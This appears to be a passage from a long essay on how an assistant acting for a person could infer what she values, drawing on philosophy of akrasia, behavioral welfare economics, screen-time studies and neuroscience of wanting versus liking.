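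Nomy Arpaly gives the less dramatic example of Emily, who has always thought it best to get a Ph.D. in chemistry. Every so often she reconsiders, dismisses her growing restlessness and sadness, and decides to persevere. But her talents don't suit chemistry, and the people who do well in her program are very unlike her. One day she quits on impulse, still believing that she should stay. Arpaly thinks Emily acts rationally without knowing it, because quitting fits more of her beliefs and desires than staying does. "An agent's best judgment is just another belief," she writes, and it can be wrong like any other. The same reasoning applies to Huck, whose affection for Jim fits with far more of what he knows and cares about than his belief about property does.

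Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily is still reasoning badly, because she ignores her own conclusion that the reasons favor staying, and that her feelings were right only by luck. This is a fair criticism of Emily, but someone acting on her behalf doesn't need to judge how well she reasons. He needs to know what matters to her, and if Arpaly has described the case correctly, her restlessness is better evidence of that than her plan.

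Arpaly's test of fit also helps somewhat with the addict. If his craving conflicts with his work, friendships and plans, while his wish to quit fits with all of them, the wish is better evidence for the same reason that Emily's restlessness is. But the test is hard to apply. Emily herself applied something like it several times and got the wrong answer, and an outsider would know less about her than she does.

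### Is akrasia just an unusual preference?

All of these philosophers assume a real conflict inside the person, but the economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Economics of Szasz* (2006) that there often isn't one. He builds on Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth. The economic theory of consumer choice explains behavior by preferences (what people want) and constraints (what they are able to do). Flu is mostly a constraint, since it keeps people from performing as well as usual. Alcoholism, on Caplan's account, is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other things, and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a strong dislike of work combined with a taste for variety. He argues that a choice isn't an illness just because most people would choose differently. Writing on the economics website Econlib (2018), he estimated that perhaps 95% of alcoholics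 simply value drink more than their families.

Caplan's test for telling inability from preference is to imagine a gun to the person's head. If the threat would make an alcoholic stop drinking, he was able to stop and preferred not to. If it wouldn't change what he does, we are probably asking the impossible. A later summary on Econlib applies the test to a diabetic, who can't normalize her insulin by willpower however we threaten her, and to an overeater, who can put down the doughnut. Alcoholics say they want to quit, but Caplan discounts these statements because expressing regret is a good way to avoid punishment and disapproval.

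Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied in 2015 in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*. He compares Alice, who has ADHD and depression, with Bob, a hard-working executive who has the flu. This week both are calling in sick, failing to concentrate and lying in bed, and both wish they weren't. Caplan would say that Alice has unusual preferences and Bob has a constraint, but Alexander can't find a difference in what they do or say that would justify this distinction. He finds it plausible that depression is a misfiring of the same immune response that keeps Bob in bed. Similarly, someone who has slept for an hour and rushes through his work to get home for a nap could be said to prefer napping to working, but nobody would congratulate him on getting what he wants. He needs more sleep, and he would say so himself.

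Alexander's best example is an alcoholic who hits bottom, joins Alcoholics Anonymous and goes to meetings three times a week for three years. After a very bad day he binges, and he is so ashamed that he attempts suicide. The hospital revives him and he goes back to his meetings. If his conduct shows his preferences, he prefers a strange sequence of meetings, a binge and an overwhelming wish to die. If he really prefers drinking and everything else is pretense, then he went to meetings for three years and nearly died to excuse one night that probably nobody would have blamed him for. Alexander adds that an observer this suspicious could prove anything, including that Caplan, a well-known libertarian, is secretly a Republican who writes his books to mislead people.

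In 2006 Caplan allowed that models with several selves, or with a bias toward the present, might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit, but he denied that they fit the hard-core addict who only wants to be left alone. Alexander thinks Caplan concedes nearly everything here, since most people with these disorders do want to be rid of them. He says that about 95% of people who see an outpatient psychiatrist go by choice. He also doubts that the remaining drinkers are simply content with drinking, since many refuse help because they expect to lose alcohol and get nothing in exchange.

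Years later, in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan replied that Alexander had mostly described his position fairly but had barely mentioned his evidence that many supposed mental illnesses respond to incentives. He also refined his answer about flu, saying that it both limits what people can do and changes what they prefer. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020) quotes this reply along with the gun test.

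Even if Caplan is right about the incentives, his conclusion doesn't follow. The gun test shows whether a person could have done otherwise, and akrasia by definition requires that they could. Sam would surely put down the wine at gunpoint, but so would a man who thinks wine is the best thing in life. The test can therefore separate akrasia from compulsion, but not from an ordinary preference. That second distinction requires other evidence, such as what Sam says, how he feels the next day and whether he pours the rest down the sink. Caplan's warning about insincere statements still deserves attention, but it applies best when admitting the preference would harm the person and professing regret takes little effort, and attending meetings for three years takes a lot of effort.

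### How observers decide

People who have to label a conflict for a machine will rely on their everyday sense of weakness and strength, which some researchers have studied. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, May and Holton (2010) gave people short stories and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the main character displayed weakness of will. The first experiment had 97 participants, with about 25 reading each of four stories. A dieter eats donuts against both his judgement and his resolution. A Victorian wife starts an affair that she thinks is wrong but has planned. A boy decides to play football against his better judgement and then loses his nerve. A woman with no qualms seduces a colleague. The second experiment, with 274 students, used four versions of one story about skydiving.

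| What the character went against | Mean rating, first experiment | Mean rating, skydiving |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgement only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Both factors raised the ratings, but neither alone produced clear agreement. Holton and Joshua May acknowledge that this counts against Holton's earlier claim that ordinary people care only about resolutions. They suggest that weakness of will is a loose cluster of features with no strict definition.

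The skydiving ratings were about a point lower throughout, so May and Holton ran a third experiment to see whether morality was affecting the ratings. 117 students read about Phil, who resolves to stay in and read but goes out with friends. He is studying either French literature or Nazi texts, and his friends want either to watch a movie or to get drunk and pick fights with immigrant kids. The students rated Phil as more weak-willed when the evening out was bad (5.73 and 5.52) than when it was harmless (5.23 and 4.89), a difference of about half a point that was only just statistically significant. What he was reading made no clear difference, so the students were willing to call him weak-willed even for abandoning a plan they presumably despised.

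Calling someone weak doesn't settle which side is really him, and people's own morals seem to matter more on that question. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people tend to locate a person's "true self" on whichever side they themselves think good. That should make us more careful with Huck. Modern readers find it obvious that his affection for Jim is the real Huck and his belief about property isn't, but a slaveholder might have found the reverse just as obvious. We can still say that Huck acted well, though it is harder to show that we learned this from evidence about him.

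People also report deciding against their own preferences for reasons other than temptation. In *Decisions Against Preferences*, Messerli and Reuter asked participants to imagine that they had agreed to help an acquaintance or a colleague move furniture one morning, but the day turned out warm and friends invited them to a lake. Participants rated the value of each option from 0 to 10, "all things considered", and then said which they would choose. About 31% of those who chose to move furniture had rated the lake higher. Choices matched ratings significantly more closely in a comparison group that chose between a beach holiday and a city trip. The study had 115 participants across three groups.

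People in the first study may have rated only how much fun the day would be and left out the promise. Messerli and Reuter therefore ran a second study with 98 people and first told them to count every positive and negative aspect of an option. The shares were 37% for the acquaintance and 26% for the colleague, so the instruction made little overall difference. But the choices were hypothetical, and participants may still have taken "value" to mean something narrower than everything that mattered to them.

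Amartya Sen would say that these people act out of commitment, which can move someone to do what he thinks right even though he prefers something else. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that a commitment affects choice by changing what a person prefers, all things considered, so the conflict disappears once the person has counted every consideration. Messerli and Reuter think their results favor Sen. The results at least show that a rating and a choice can disagree without weakness of will. Davidson described a similar case, in which a person gets out of bed to brush her teeth although she judges that it would be better to stay there.

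### Trusting the same side every time

The cases of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, Huck and a man who has promised to move furniture show the drawbacks of always following a person's judgement or always following her conduct, though either rule would let an assistant avoid this interpretation.

If the assistant trusts judgement, it will help the addict stay off the drug. That seems right, as long as it doesn't ask for his judgement only during a craving, when he may have talked himself into one more dose. If it trusts conduct, it will order him more of the drug. Caplan might reply that the addict wants this, but the addict disagrees, and the rule of trusting conduct gives the assistant no reason to listen to him.

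An assistant that trusted Huck's judgement would help him hand Jim over, while one that trusted his conduct would help keep Jim hidden. The second result is better, but it depends on Huck happening to act well. If he had overcome his feelings and turned Jim in, the same assistant would have helped with that too.

Suppose the man who promised to help his colleague move furniture is one of those who rated the lake higher but chose to help. An assistant that trusts his judgement must decide which judgement to use. It might send his colleague an excuse because he rated the lake higher, or help him keep his word because he believes he ought to. An assistant that trusts his conduct will get him to the apartment by ten, but it will also record that he prefers moving furniture to swimming, and may volunteer him the next time someone moves. To avoid that mistake, it would have to know about the promise,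 much as Erna's host had to know about her manners to understand why she left the last apple.

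## How economists correct choices for mistakes

Economists who study people's mistakes have mostly kept choice as the guide to what is good for someone, but they argue about which choices to count. An assistant built on this approach would start by counting both the sixty taps and the charger in the kitchen, and would need a reason to ignore either.

### Unambiguous choice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a criterion that works even when a person's choices conflict. Option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If a woman never orders coffee when she could have tea, tea is better for her by this criterion. If she sometimes orders coffee and sometimes tea when both are on the menu, the criterion doesn't rank them.

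"Never" has to hold under all of what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions, which are circumstances that may change what a person chooses but that the observer doesn't count as part of the outcome. Examples are the order of a list, the default option, a number she has just heard and the time at which she decides. They suggest distinguishing these conditions from features of the outcome by asking what would stay the same if somebody else made the choice for her. A red car would still be red if a planner picked it, so color is part of the outcome, but it would no longer have been chosen by her on the spot, so that is an ancillary condition.

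However erratic the person is, this ranking can't go round in a circle. Suppose tea beat coffee, coffee beat juice and juice beat tea, and then offer her all three. She can't take coffee, because tea is there, and for the same reason she can't take juice or tea. But she takes something, so at least one of the three rankings was false. (The argument needs her choice from the full menu. An observer who has seen only pairs can still find a circle.)

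The criterion also never contradicts her choices. If she picks an item in any circumstance that counts, it can't rank below anything else on that menu, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other ranking with this property can settle more comparisons. Some comparisons still remain unsettled. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who picks strawberry jam whenever there is just one other flavor, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Perhaps she likes buying nothing best, or perhaps thirty jars were too many to think about. Her choices fit both explanations, so the criterion doesn't rule out either one.

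### Present bias

People often plan to do something unpleasant and then put it off when the day comes. Economists usually model this as present bias, in which everything that isn't immediate loses a fixed share of its weight. In the version that David Laibson popularized in 1997, a person choosing today maximizes

u(today) + β × [δ × u(tomorrow) + δ² × u(the day after) + …]

Here u is how good each day is, δ measures ordinary patience, and β, a number below 1, reduces the weight of every future day by the same proportion. This example uses β = 0.5 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, δ = 1.

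Suppose a task costs her 6 on the day she does it and pays her 10 the day after. On Monday, she considers doing it on Thursday. The cost and the payment are both in the future, so she halves both. The task is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 to her, and she plans to do it. On Thursday, the cost and the payment are unchanged, but the cost is now immediate and counts in full. The task is now worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 to her, and she skips it.

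The two choices differ only in when she makes them, which is an ancillary condition. On Monday she chooses to do the task, and on Thursday she chooses to skip it, so neither option is unambiguously chosen over the other and the criterion cannot rank them at this payment. When planning ahead, she accepts any payment above 6, but on the day she accepts only payments above 12. The criterion therefore favors doing the task for payments above 12 and skipping it for payments below 6. It gives no ranking for payments in between, where her choices conflict and she needs help.

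The gap widens over longer periods, because she may face a new temptation at every step. Bernheim and Rangel show that one plan is unambiguously chosen over another only if it still comes out ahead when its own payoffs are multiplied by β for every day of delay and the other plan's are multiplied by β only once. With a mild β of 0.95 per day, a payoff thirty days away counts for about 21% of its value in the first plan and 95% in the second. The criterion is therefore of some use against short-term procrastination but very little for retirement saving.

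If we asked her which of her two choices she wants to count, she would have to answer before Thursday, from the same distance as her original plan. Her answer would be one more choice made from a distance, and Bernheim and Rangel point out that it can't show whether the distant view or the close one is the better guide.

### Discarding choices

Bernheim and Rangel do allow an observer to discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. She may not have noticed an option, or may have forgotten or wrongly predicted what it would lead to. In their example, a man picks one option when he hears the alternatives described and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark for him to read, we should go by the choice he made after hearing the description. They also mention American visitors to Britain who look left, step off the curb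 and get hit by a car coming from the right, which nobody takes as evidence that they wanted to be hit.

On this account, a mistake is a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in sound ones. Someone who makes a mistake is wrong about her options, but her wishes needn't be wrong. If the woman skipped the task on Thursday because she had forgotten about the payment, we can discard that choice. Only Monday's choice is left, so the criterion favors doing the task. If instead she had badly underestimated the work when she chose on Monday, we should discard Monday's choice, and the criterion favors skipping the task.

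In the original example, though, she understood everything on both days. Her β is the weight she puts on the future, and the arithmetic doesn't show that this weight is a misunderstanding. To discard Thursday's choice, an observer needs a further normative assumption, and many economists assume that the long view is the right one. Bernheim and Rangel note that choosing in advance may protect her from a lapse of self-control, but that she may also fail to appreciate a cost properly until she faces it.

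Counting choices doesn't resolve this either. The person favors the task on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and opposes it only on Thursday. But if we count the decisions people make, choices like Thursday's may be more common, since few of us plan a chore three days ahead and all of us face it on the day. People can also think best in circumstances that are rare.

Evidence about the brain can sometimes help identify mistaken choices. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated drug use damages the brain's system for predicting rewards from cues, so an addict who chooses near those cues relies on a bad forecast. They would instead use the choices he makes away from those cues, including any steps he takes in advance to limit his later choices. If someone showed that a phone by the bed affected the woman in the same way, that would be a reason to discount her taps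 and count the evenings when she leaves the charger in the kitchen. For people with dementia, nearly every choice may be suspect, so Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose thinking is sound.

### How much the criterion settles

Bouacida and Martin (2017), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested the criterion on two sets of data without discarding any choices. One came from an experiment in which 102 students chose among payment plans, and the other from ten years of scanned grocery purchases by 1,190 people living alone. About half the students and all the shoppers made choices that no single ranking could fit. Even for these people, the criterion left an average of 1.32 options per menu for the students and 1.33 for the shoppers, though skeptics had expected a criterion this cautious to leave almost everything open.

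That is a good deal of guidance, but the grocery result is weaker than it looks. Nobody sees a shopper choose from every possible menu, so "never chosen" means only "not chosen so far", and for about a fifth of the shoppers the ranking contained cycles. Neither dataset was designed to study temptation, where reversals should be most common. A precise answer can also be wrong. If someone reliably picks what she likes least, as in Rubinstein and Salant's example, the method would pick out her least-liked option as the single best one on every menu.

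### Asking people about their own rules

An observer who suspects a mistake could also show the person her choices and ask if she would change them. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) let people reconsider hypothetical choices that conflicted, to better measure how they felt about risk. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) also asked people beforehand which rules they wanted to follow.

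Their 110 participants, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, saw six rules of rational choice. According to one, a person who picks a gamble from a set of three should still pick it when one of the others is taken away. (Erna breaks this rule when she takes the apple only if there is also an orange.) With money at stake, participants could let each rule make a choice for them or choose for themselves. They also saw an absurd opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, then you prefer C to A". About 85% let a standard rule make the choice, and about 10% let an opposite one do so.

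Participants then chose among gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people tend to break the rules on them. Participants broke rules they had endorsed 30% of the time and rules they hadn't endorsed 24% of the time, which is not a clear difference. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had endorsed. One screen shows a person who chose a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 when a 20% chance of $7 was also available, then switched to the $6 gamble when the $7 gamble wasn't available. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

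| Response to a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the gambles to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. The comparison with the opposite rules shows that people weren't just deferring to whatever rule was on the screen.

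The result doesn't hold for every rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data one rule at a time and accounted for each person having given several answers. People were reliably more willing to fix their gambles to follow the standard rule than to follow its opposite in only two cases, the rule about removing an option and the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Bayle and colleagues then tested the first rule on 451 new participants online. Those who had broken the rule fixed 21% of their violations on average, against 7% for the opposite rule. About half of this group had also endorsed the opposite rule, which suggests many weren't reading closely.

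Three of the four remaining rules involve mixing gambles together, and people may have broken them without noticing or because they understood and disagreed. Under one of these, the independence rule, someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when each is mixed with the same third gamble. In older experiments, people kept violating this rule after hearing the arguments for it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online follow-up with 500 people, participants changed 31% of their conflicting gambles to fit the rule and 31% to fit its opposite. Those who did worse on a test of careful reasoning were more inclined to change their choices to fit the standard rule than to drop it, which suggests they were deferring to the rule rather than coming to understand it.

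*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports another complaint, that sensible rules look better beside absurd ones and that participants heard no reasons to reject the sensible rules, such as wanting to avoid regret. So an assistant that points out an inconsistency and asks about it can learn something when the rule is simple, but when the rule is hard to follow, it will have trouble telling whether a person doesn't understand the rule or doesn't agree with it.

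### Paying people to put down their phones

A commitment device is anything a person uses now to restrict or penalize her later choices, such as the charger in the kitchen. People who want such devices presumably expect to choose differently later and want to prevent that.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested this on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in the spring of 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for 153 minutes a day.

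A random quarter of the participants could earn a bonus of $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This comes to $2.50 for every hour not spent on these apps. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group, a 39% reduction, so a good part of their scrolling was worth less to them than $2.50 an hour. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, apparently because using the apps less had weakened the habit.

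Participants predicted the lasting effect accurately, but they barely acted on that knowledge. They knew of the bonus three weeks before it began, and cutting down early would have made the paid weeks easier. Their early response was about 12% of what Allcott and colleagues' model implies for people who take full account of their habits.

Separately, a random 60% of participants got a tool for setting daily time limits on any app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Some people could extend a limit as soon as they hit it, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. Without being paid to, 89% set a limit that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such a limit in the last weeks of the study. The limits would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but people extended them often enough that use of the six apps fell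 by only 22 minutes, or 16%. About half of that time went to other apps. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues built a model to estimate from these results the share of use that self-control problems cause. In the model, temptation makes each minute of use more appealing in the moment than the person would have considered it in advance. Use also builds a habit, which fades over time but makes later use more appealing. They assumed that the limits removed temptation entirely, which is conservative because people often extended the limits. Under this assumption, temptation directly adds 22 minutes of use a day. Because less use also weakens the habit, removing temptation would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%.

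The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade. The participants volunteered at the start of a pandemic, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched the screen time they said was ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that merely offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. But reweighting the sample to resemble American adults raised the estimate.

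In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress how much people differ. Self-control problems accounted for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than a hundred for 13%, so a single rule for everyone would fit badly. They estimate that the overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. Estimates of what people gain from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. A person can use something too much and still be far better off with it than without it, so an assistant that deleted the video app could easily do more harm than the scrolling does.

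Short videos have spread widely since 2020, and the brief warns that newer features may have changed how strong the problem is. It also suggests sorting features that raise screen time by what people would choose in advance. A feature is entertaining if they would want to spend more time with it and addictive if they would want to restrict it, a distinction that total screen time can't show. The delays before extending a limit use the same idea, since someone deciding at 12:40 whether to watch videos at 1:00 is under less pressure than someone deciding about the next clip. It is still unclear how long the delay should be.

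### Do people really want to be bound?

Buying a commitment device is weaker evidence of a self-control problem than it looks, because people may take one out of confusion or to please the researcher. Mariana Carrera and her co-authors offered gym members contracts that committed them to more visits. Many accepted, and about half of those also accepted a contract for fewer visits. Hardly anyone needs help both to go more often and to go less often, so a good part of the demand was noise.

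Allcott and colleagues reply that the gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, while their own participants kept and adjusted limits for twelve weeks. Participants who used the limits more also scored higher on other measures of perceived self-control problems, a pattern not found in the gym study. Allcott and colleagues also estimated those problems from how much people valued the bonus, a method Carrera's group prefers, and got a larger estimate.

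The reply is convincing about the group as a whole, though it would be stronger if the phone study had included the equivalent of the gym study's best check, an equally available tool for committing to more screen time. The worry remains for any one person. An assistant learns very little from seeing its user set a limit once, during setup, on a screen that encouraged her to, but it learns much more if she is still setting it in the third month.

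### The inner rational agent

In a 2016 critique, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to an assumption behind much of this work. They say behavioral economists tend to treat a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist tries to undo the distortion. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden don't think there is any such agent to recover. A diner might take whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect attention, memory and logic, she may still feel like cake when she sees cake first, without any error in her reasoning.

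Bernheim and Rangel have a good answer for their criterion, because it doesn't assume that true preferences exist. They hold that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whatever the reasons behind them. If the diner sometimes takes cake and sometimes fruit, the criterion leaves the two unranked. They can also discard the choice of a diner who didn't see the fruit without assuming an inner agent, because she was wrong about what was on the counter. The same applies to the pedestrian who looks the wrong way.

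The objection is much harder to answer for present bias. Nobody in the phone study was mistaken about what Facebook was, and the 31% measures how far their use exceeded what they would have chosen in advance. Calling that excess a mistake means favoring what people planned over what they did. Allcott and colleagues can reply that the participants favored the plan themselves, since they set the limits and gave up money to keep them. This reply is fair, and better than appealing to a hidden self. But setting a limit is also a choice made in advance, and Emily's plan to finish her chemistry degree shows that a person can hold to a plan for years and be wrong about it.

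Sugden proposes to stop looking for the preferences a person would have without error, and to care instead about her opportunities to get whatever she turns out to want. An assistant that followed him could still offer the woman with the phone a limit to set for herself, since that gives her one more option, but it could not justify locking the app by pointing to what she said at lunch.

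## What emotional responses can reveal

An observer who knew only the choices of the woman with the phone would not learn that she feels flat. Her feelings are a separate kind of evidence, and they seem harder to dismiss as mistakes. A person can order a dish by mistake, but it would be odd to say she enjoyed it by mistake. Still, "how she feels" covers several states, and each is evidence about something different.

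### Pleasantness, mood and emotion

Momentary pleasantness is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts. It is evidence about what the person is doing right then. If a woman watching short videos laughs at the fourth clip but not the sixtieth, she got more from the fourth. A mood lasts longer and isn't about anything in particular. A week of low mood suggests that something is wrong, but the cause could be her job, a virus or the time of year.

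Emotions such as guilt and pride are about something. If a mother feels guilty for snapping at her son, she probably cares about being patient with him, and an observer can learn this without asking her. An emotion can be informative even when the belief behind it is false. Suppose she is proud of her son's exam result until the school admits that it mixed up two papers. Her pride disappears, but it was good evidence that she cares how he does.

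Her flatness at twenty to one may be a response to the clips, in which case she is getting very little from them. She may also have felt flat already when she went to bed, in which case her mood would not be evidence about the clips. One way to find out is to see whether the flatness lifts when she does something else.

### Why feelings might track values

The simplest reason to count feelings as evidence is that pleasure is one of the things people value. Someone who refuses Nozick's experience machine because she wants to write a real novel will still pay for a good dinner. Affect is the most direct evidence of how much she values such pleasures, but it doesn't help show how much she values writing a real novel.

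Emotions may also contain judgements about what matters. According to appraisal theories, an emotion follows from an evaluation of events, so a person feels sad when she thinks something she values is gone for good. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, stresses that events with nothing physical in common can produce the same evaluation. People are sad when a parent dies and when a first love ends. If cloning oneself became possible, a man who wanted a clone and thought he had missed his chance would be sad too. An observer who notices what saddens someone can learn of values that nobody would have thought to list.

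Sotala proposes that the brain stores what it has learned about value as affect, in the form of feelings attached to concepts. This would explain why thinking of "home" or "dentist" brings a slight pleasant or unpleasant feeling. He borrows reinforcement learning's distinction between reward, which is received now, and the value of a situation, which is the future reward one can expect from it. When a hungry person turns onto the street with her favorite bakery, her situation becomes more valuable even though she has not yet received a reward. Sotala defines a person's values as concepts that summarize situations in which she has received rewards and that she has come to value for their own sake.

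Feelings behave in some ways as stored values should. A program that learns by reinforcement passes value backward, from a good or bad outcome to the situations that lead to it. Fear spreads backward too. For example, a person who is afraid of snakes turns down a trip to the zoo, and later grows anxious about any occasion where someone might invite her to one. Stored values should also change with the state of the body. Rats usually dislike very salty tastes, but when they are short of salt they start wanting it, even before they could have learned that they now like it.

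Wanting and liking don't always coincide, so Sotala has to decide which of them indicates a value. He picks liking, because wanting something without liking it seems closer to a compulsion, and he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also concedes that his framework is still too vague to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order wishes. Taken literally, the framework also implies that avoiding zoos is one of the values of the person who is afraid of snakes, although she would probably much rather lose the fear.

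### Finding out what one values

Wentworth and Lorell, in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, avoid this consequence by treating feelings as evidence of a person's values rather than as the values themselves. They start from the fact that someone who tries a thing she thought she wanted and finds it dull will say she was wrong about wanting it, as if evidence had contradicted a belief about her own values. They propose that this evidence is reward, meaning the brain's signals that something is good or bad, many of which people feel.

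Their example is a diner who tries escamoles in Mexico and enjoys them, so she raises her estimate of how much she values the dish. Then she learns that escamoles are ant larvae. She pictures them squirming, feels disgusted and lowers her estimate. When somebody tells her that they are very healthy, she feels no pleasure, but she already believes that she values health, so she raises the estimate again by ordinary reasoning. Finally, she realizes that she would feel disgusted by any insect in her mouth, whatever her values were, so she can learn little about them from her disgust. She undoes part of the earlier reduction, though she may still feel some disgust as she eats.

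Statisticians call this last step explaining away. A wet pavement is evidence of rain until you notice the sprinkler. The step lets a person overrule a feeling without denying that she has it. That seems right for the ant larvae, but the step is only as reliable as her theory of where the feeling came from. Emily, the chemistry student, explained away her restlessness for years, and if Arpaly is right about her, it was the best evidence she had. The man whose church taught him that his attraction to men was wrong could dismiss the attraction as temptation or his shame as a product of his upbringing, and the method gives him no way to decide between them.

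It also requires assuming that reward carries information about values. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense, much like his assumption about regret, and few people could reflect on their own lives without making it.

### Wanting without liking

Sotala's choice between wanting and liking rests on experiments by Kent Berridge, whose work Heathwood used to separate two senses of "desire". In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Their best evidence came from Roy Wise, who found that animals on dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stop working for food, as they do when the food stops coming. This suggested that the food no longer gave them pleasure. But an animal might also stop because it no longer wanted food that it would still have enjoyed, and measuring how much it eats can't distinguish between these explanations.

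Berridge and his colleagues instead measured facial reactions to taste, as he describes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018). Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as do apes, monkeys and rats. The experimenter puts the liquid straight into the rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to approach or choose it. This matters, according to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, because any test in which an animal feeds itself measures its motivation along with its pleasure.

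Berridge had believed in the pleasure theory himself and expected the experiments to confirm it.

| What the researchers did to the rats | Pursuit of food | Facial reactions to a sweet taste |
|---|---|---|
| Gave them drugs that block dopamine | Fell | No change |
| Destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the brain's reward circuits | Stopped entirely | Normal |
| Stimulated the dopamine system with an electrode | Rose sharply | No increase |

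The rats in the second row had lost 98 to 99% of their dopamine in the relevant regions and never ate or drank voluntarily. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports two further results that count against the idea that their facial expressions were only reflexes, cut off from any pleasure they had left. The rats gaped at the sweet taste after being trained to have an aversion to it, and they responded more positively to a different sweet taste when given a drug that makes food tastier without acting through dopamine.

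A rat that licks its lips may or may not feel anything. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling, and that the way to find out about feelings is to ask. Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means the measurable reaction, with or without a feeling. The objection became much weaker for this purpose once researchers began asking people, around 2000. Drugs that block dopamine, and diets that lower it, reduced how much more food, cocaine or heroin people said they wanted, but not how much they said they enjoyed it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. Raising dopamine with medication doesn't make ordinary people report more pleasure.

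Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on this split in 1993. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to the drug and to anything associated with it, and the change can last for years after the last dose. Wanting then grows while liking stays the same or declines. The theory accounts for relapse long after withdrawal has ended, which is hard to explain if people take drugs only for pleasure or to escape distress. It is meant to cover only some drug users, since just 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

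Some of the best human evidence that people can want something more without enjoying it more comes from a side effect of newer Parkinson's medicines, which directly stimulate certain dopamine receptors. Berridge reports that 15% or more of the patients who take them develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping, that typically decline when doctors reduce the dose. These patients had been among the people least likely to become addicts, and they don't seem to enjoy their new pursuits any more than before.

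In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water and another for a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling or any measurable change in the heart. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Judged by their choices alone, they preferred something they couldn't feel and didn't know they were getting. It is hard to see how satisfying that preference would benefit them.

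*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding a thing is, and that many of the exceptions come from illness or artificial interference with dopamine. If so, a healthy person's desire for soup at lunch is decent evidence that she will like it. The question for the woman with the phone is whether her desire for short videos follows how rewarding they are, as with soup, or exceeds it, as with cocaine. Brain scans of people with gambling, shopping or internet addictions show unusually strong reactions to cues related to their addiction, and Berridge reads these as signs of the same process as in drug addiction. But people who simply enjoy something a great deal would presumably react strongly to its cues too.

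Her sixty taps could also be habit, like the lever-pressing of the overtrained rats. Robinson and Berridge doubt that habit explains drug addiction, because people who need drugs have to find money and a dealer under new circumstances every day, which takes ingenuity. Watching the next clip takes no ingenuity, so their argument gives much less reason to doubt that habit explains scrolling.

### Asking, and reading faces

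The most common way to measure affect is to ask people how they feel. A researcher's app might prompt someone several times a day to rate how good she feels, from 0 to 10. This relies less on memory than asking her about last week, and remembered happiness can differ from happiness in the moment. But a rating is still a verbal report, so it has some of the same faults. Some people can't put their emotions into words, a condition called alexithymia, and others have an emotion without noticing it. Paying attention to a pleasure can also make it fade.

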